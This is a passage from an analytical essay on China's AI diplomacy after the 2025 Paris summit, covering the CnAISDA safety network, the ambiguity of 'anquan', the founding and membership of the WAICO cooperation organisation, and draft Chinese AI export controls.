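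Fu blamed the United States for poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation. She also defended open-source models against Bengio's worry that criminals could misuse them, arguing that open code lets people find and fix weaknesses. The Tsinghua account calls the discussion "lively", while Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* calls it "testy" and introduces her as a representative of China. She has close ties to the government but no longer holds office, so her remarks are weaker evidence of official policy than Ding's.

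### The network that China launched in Paris

Fu also told the audience that China now had a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. This was CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which held its launch at an official side event the next day. It has eight founding members:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
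- three laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two think tanks linked to the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

The fullest study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on interviews with dozens of people. It describes CnAISDA as a coalition whose main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models itself. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than a hundred staff, while CnAISDA appeared to have no budget or employees of its own, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. By using a network, the government avoided choosing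 among several institutions that had been competing for the role.

Singer and colleagues believe the people leading the network are sincere. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, had told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if humanity did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". But Singer and colleagues suspect the government supported the network mostly to get a seat in international discussions. The network's official status was also unclear at first. Fu said it had government support, but according to Concordia AI no government representative publicly endorsed it in the weeks after the launch, even though Zhang was in Paris on launch day.

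The document that CnAISDA presented at the launch went well beyond the Paris statement. It called for scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" and to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also called for countries to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. The Chinese version is a little weaker because it calls for early warning but omits "thresholds". The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues interpret as a possible adjustment to each audience.

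CnAISDA has since become more active, but its nature has changed little. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it hosted panels with foreign experts and reissued safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, still found that it had no dedicated staff or budget, though an official of China's powerful economic planning agency had by then confirmed the government's backing. At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA brought together more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain and the United States, to discuss how to evaluate advanced models and recognise each other's safety standards, according to the *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

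The member institutions do the testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran its tests with software from the British institute. CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported. Elmgren and colleagues judged in 2025 that Chinese safety work remained far less mature than American work.

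### What did Zhang promise to "safeguard"?

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington and sat on the summit's steering committee, found it "stunning" that discussions about promoting safe and reliable AI were left to the Chinese. Politico's newsletter *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) placed her remark right after Xinhua's report that Zhang was willing to work with other countries to "safeguard security". The newsletter does not explicitly connect her remark to Zhang's pledge, though the placement suggests it, and she may have had Fu Ying or CnAISDA in mind.

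The pledge is a poor example because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. DigiChina points out that it appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and that balancing *anquan* with development is one of Xi's central political messages. According to Concordia AI's summary of the speech, Zhang stressed China's commitment to cooperation that would promote development while safeguarding security. This looks like Xi's standard pairing, which a Chinese official could also use about food or finance.

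Chinese AI policy uses *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", in several senses. Singer and colleagues note that early Chinese rules on AI-generated content were mainly concerned with "content security", or preventing models from producing politically unwelcome material. The Politburo session of 28 February put AI in the same category as disaster prevention, food and drug safety and cybersecurity. CnAISDA's launch document uses *anquan* for the prevention of catastrophe. Zhang's sentence is compatible with all of these senses, so there is too little evidence to interpret it as a promise to prevent loss of control over AI, or as a reference only to state security.

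English speakers were also blurring the distinction between safety and security. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both terms, so it cannot express the change on its own.

### Did the safety debate cool?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the appetite for significant regulation had waned, and that a major security incident involving a more powerful model might revive concern. Singer and colleagues expected an incident could have a similar effect in China. If they were right, the debate would be quieter until there was stronger evidence of risk.

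That forecast held up better for summit diplomacy than for Chinese policy. In April 2025, two months after Paris, the Politburo held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. On 14 September 2026 the government issued the third version of its AI safety governance framework. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presented it as a response to the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The same day, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same dangers.

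Governments later took up AI safety again, at a higher level than in Paris. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xi said that AI must stay under human control. But neither side agreed to slow down, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown, which China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering".

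That refusal is consistent with Ding's speech at Davos. China's stated policy supports testing, early warning and human control as long as they do not hold back its development, and Elmgren and colleagues likewise rank safety second to growth among Beijing's priorities. The Paris summit matched China's positions on access, development and the role of the UN, but not the Global AI Governance Initiative's call for testing by level of risk or the red lines that CnAISDA proposed near the main hall. China could still sign comfortably because the statement omitted these demands but did not rule them out.

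## Did Paris help China's bid to lead AI cooperation with developing countries?

China had been seeking developing countries' support on AI for more than a year when Zhang arrived in Paris. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on international cooperation to build countries' capacity in AI. *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that more than 140 countries backed it. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, notes that it passed by consensus. Since no country objected, not even the United States, the resolution is weak evidence that governments wanted Beijing to lead.

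China and Zambia also co-chair a "Group of Friends" of about eighty countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on the subject. In January 2025 China set up an AI cooperation centre in Shanghai for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. When Zhang called for more inclusive AI a few weeks later, he was repeating an offer Beijing had made elsewhere.

### How Chinese state media presented Paris

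In an article published two days after the summit, Cao opened by writing that, according to analysts, the American refusal to sign the Paris statement had given China's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance". But Cao quoted only two analysts, and neither mentioned the refusal. Yasir Habib Khan, who heads a research institute in Pakistan, said that China offered developing countries great opportunities and that its emphasis on national sovereignty would let them keep control of their data. Andy Mok, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, had written for CGTN that DeepSeek showed how China wanted to treat technology as a public good.

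The article also reports that global leaders in Paris were "hailing" China's progress and its initiative. It then quotes only one of them, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" but did not mention China in the quoted remarks.

State media were already making the argument about DeepSeek before the summit opened. On 9 February, Global Times' *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025) quoted two Chinese academics who were attending. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a speaker at China's official side event, said that DeepSeek had broken the monopoly of a few large companies and made it cheaper to take part in AI. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, said that good open-source models gave less developed countries free access to high-quality AI, but that this access made rules against misuse more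 urgent. Later state coverage tended to omit her qualification. Four days later, Cao's article repeated word for word Xue's point that DeepSeek had "reduced financial barriers for global AI participation", without naming Xue.

In *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*, a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Gong (2025) drew the sharpest contrast between China and other powers. Gong wrote that the others had come to Paris with ambitions to win a race, while China's standpoint was "benefiting humanity", and cited Zhang's speech, the 2023 initiative and the UN resolution as evidence. Gong also quoted one outsider, Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who had told The New York Times that DeepSeek showed "all countries can be part of AI". Delangue had no obvious reason to flatter Beijing, but his business depends on freely shared models,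 and he was praising a company rather than a government.

The DeepSeek argument has held up fairly well. Yao's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, says that by July 2026 the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud was running AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that downloads of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, had reached nearly a billion by August. Such totals include developers in rich countries, and a free model still needs chips and electricity that many poorer countries lack. But cheap Chinese models spread widely, and they probably would have even if Zhang had not gone to Paris.

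Governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia seem to have said little in public about Zhang's offer at the time. Their later decisions about joining a Chinese-led organisation are a better guide to what they thought of it.

### From a proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed that organisation in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference also released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covered infrastructure, shared safety testing and help for developing countries, and treated the UN as the main channel for AI governance. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* pointed out as weaknesses that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that it named no government body to carry it out. China had announced three general goals for the organisation and a "tentative" headquarters in Shanghai.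 Xi repeated the proposal that autumn, around the Asia-Pacific summit, but details were still sparse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had still not backed the new institution, even though some used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars. On 17 June Foreign Minister Wang Yi renewed the call and said that any country could join. Quartz reported that Wang spoke while the G7, a club of rich democracies, was meeting in France without China and debating whether to reserve American AI models for trusted allies. That month the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The ban gave Beijing a much more concrete example of American exclusion than Washington's refusal to sign a non-binding statement in Paris.

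On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Before then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The American restrictions may have helped, but governments do not usually negotiate a treaty in a month, so most signatories had probably been in talks for longer.

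Nobody traces WAICO to Zhang's visit. At the launch, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an AI-assisted explainer by the Indian magazine India's World, traces the organization from that initiative through a 2024 Chinese capacity-building plan to Li's proposal. It mentions the Paris summit only as one of four in a separate series that Beijing had criticised for neglecting developing countries.

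The closest thing to a link is Zhang's reported invitation to the conference where Li announced the idea, but the Foreign Ministry had already issued that invitation without him.

### Who joined, and who stayed out?

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 members as of August 2026:

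- 16 in Asia, a group in which SESEC includes Russia, with Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Vietnam among the others;
- 13 in Africa, including South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria;
- five in Latin America and the Caribbean, namely Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica;
- three in Europe, namely Belarus, Serbia and Georgia.

Chatham House described all 29 original signatories as Global South countries, but that label fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly.

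Of the 37 WAICO members on SESEC's list, only nine are among the Paris signatories listed by CNW: China, Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. Nigeria, Mexico, Thailand and India signed in Paris but are not on SESEC's list. The comparison is only a rough test of whether the summit helped, because some WAICO members may not have been in Paris and the African Union Commission signed there in its own right. The small overlap does not show that the summit put countries off joining, but it also gives no sign that China turned goodwill from the summit into members. WAICO's members appear to be mainly countries that already had close ties with Beijing, plus several large democracies.

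Those democracies had their own reasons. The Indonesian news agency ANTARA explained founding membership as a way to get Indonesia's interests into international rules from the start, an argument that would apply to almost any new rule-making forum. BRICS Africa Channel reported that South Africa sent its science minister, Blade Nzimande, to sign. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly criticised large technology companies for monopolising AI, according to Yao, and Brazil has planned about $4 billion of its own investment over four years. Working with China helps Lula reduce dependence on American companies, but Brazil's spending plan suggests that he does not want to rely on Chinese ones instead.

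India is the most important country missing from WAICO. It co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, and has its own claim to speak for developing countries. Its delegation to the Shanghai conference in July was led only by a joint secretary, a civil servant, and it was the only founding member of BRICS not to join WAICO. India's World attributes this to poor relations with China and worry about Chinese influence over critical technology.

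Indian companies have been less wary. Some start-ups build the first version of a product on a leading American model, then switch to a Chinese one to save money. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, considers dependence on either country dangerous because foreign suppliers can cut off access "overnight". Developing its own AI is expensive, and India has been slow to fund it. It spent only 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it allocated to AI in the year to March 2026.

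### What WAICO can do so far

WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, the organisation's three tasks are training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. The summary mentions no power to make binding rules. The magazine India's World says the mandate also covers technical standards, the area where outsiders see the most potential for Chinese influence. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be genuinely plural or will spread Chinese-led standards in practice.

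Accounts differ on whether WAICO is part of the UN. ANTARA placed it "under the United Nations framework", while China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, more accurately placed it outside the UN system. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China's 2023 initiative proposed that countries discuss a new international AI body inside the UN, but Beijing has now set one up outside the UN, with Guterres's public support.

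The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is not yet running. China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He said the organisation had 38 founding members and that preparations were still under way.

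A commentary from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) noted that there were few details on WAICO's funding or specific projects. The clearest commitment is Xi's promise in July of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 founding members if no other country received any. Twenty-seven places a year would be useful to a small ministry but would hardly change a country's ability to build AI.

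### Filling a gap or extending control?

In DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said China was "certainly not" pursuing a strategy of AI dominance and would gain leadership by filling gaps the United States had left as it withdrew from international bodies. He thought China's position predated the Trump administration but appealed to more people now that Washington talked about dominance and "America first".

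Basu agrees about the gaps and gives examples. The administration cut the State Department's staff and budget for digital diplomacy, and at the start of 2026 it left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber capacity. At the New Delhi summit, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said he wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards. Basu and Singer differ more over why China is filling the gaps. Basu thinks its training courses and UN resolutions both serve to spread a model of AI under state control, and he warns that a Chinese language model might censor talk of the right to protest wherever people used it.

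Basu's prediction that developing countries would not line up behind Beijing needs some revision after July, because 37 governments besides China's have now joined WAICO. His broader point, that they work with several powers at once and take what is useful from each, fits the evidence better. Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil signed in both Paris and Shanghai, and signing the WAICO agreement does not stop any of them from buying American AI.

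The record of help China has delivered is thin. Basu mentions workshops, seminars, the BRICS centre and another centre for cooperation with Laos, but doesn't say how many people they have trained. The Malaysian infrastructure that Yao describes is more substantial, though it looks like business rather than aid. China could be making the more attractive offer, as Singer says, even if its bid for leadership is "more aspirational than impactful", as CEIAS's commentary says.

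### Would China keep sharing its models?

China's promise to share AI has depended heavily on Chinese companies giving their models away, and in 2026 Beijing began to consider limiting this. In August, Chatham House cited a Financial Times report that government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad. It would not affect people who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or published papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source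 exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These exemptions protect most of what developing countries already have. A ministry or start-up that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep using them, and Beijing has no practical way to take them back. Access to new models is less certain. If the final rules require even a simplified licence for the strongest future releases, officials could delay or refuse it. Projects like Malaysia's, which run Chinese models on local infrastructure, would be more exposed than people who use a chatbot online.

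China has a reasonable case for some control over its AI exports. Zhang Linghan had warned before the Paris summit that open models needed safeguards against misuse, and the United States restricts far more. But Beijing has objected since 2023 to countries that hold back others' AI development. Under the draft, Beijing would decide which Chinese AI technologies other countries could receive, and WAICO's members would have no formal say.
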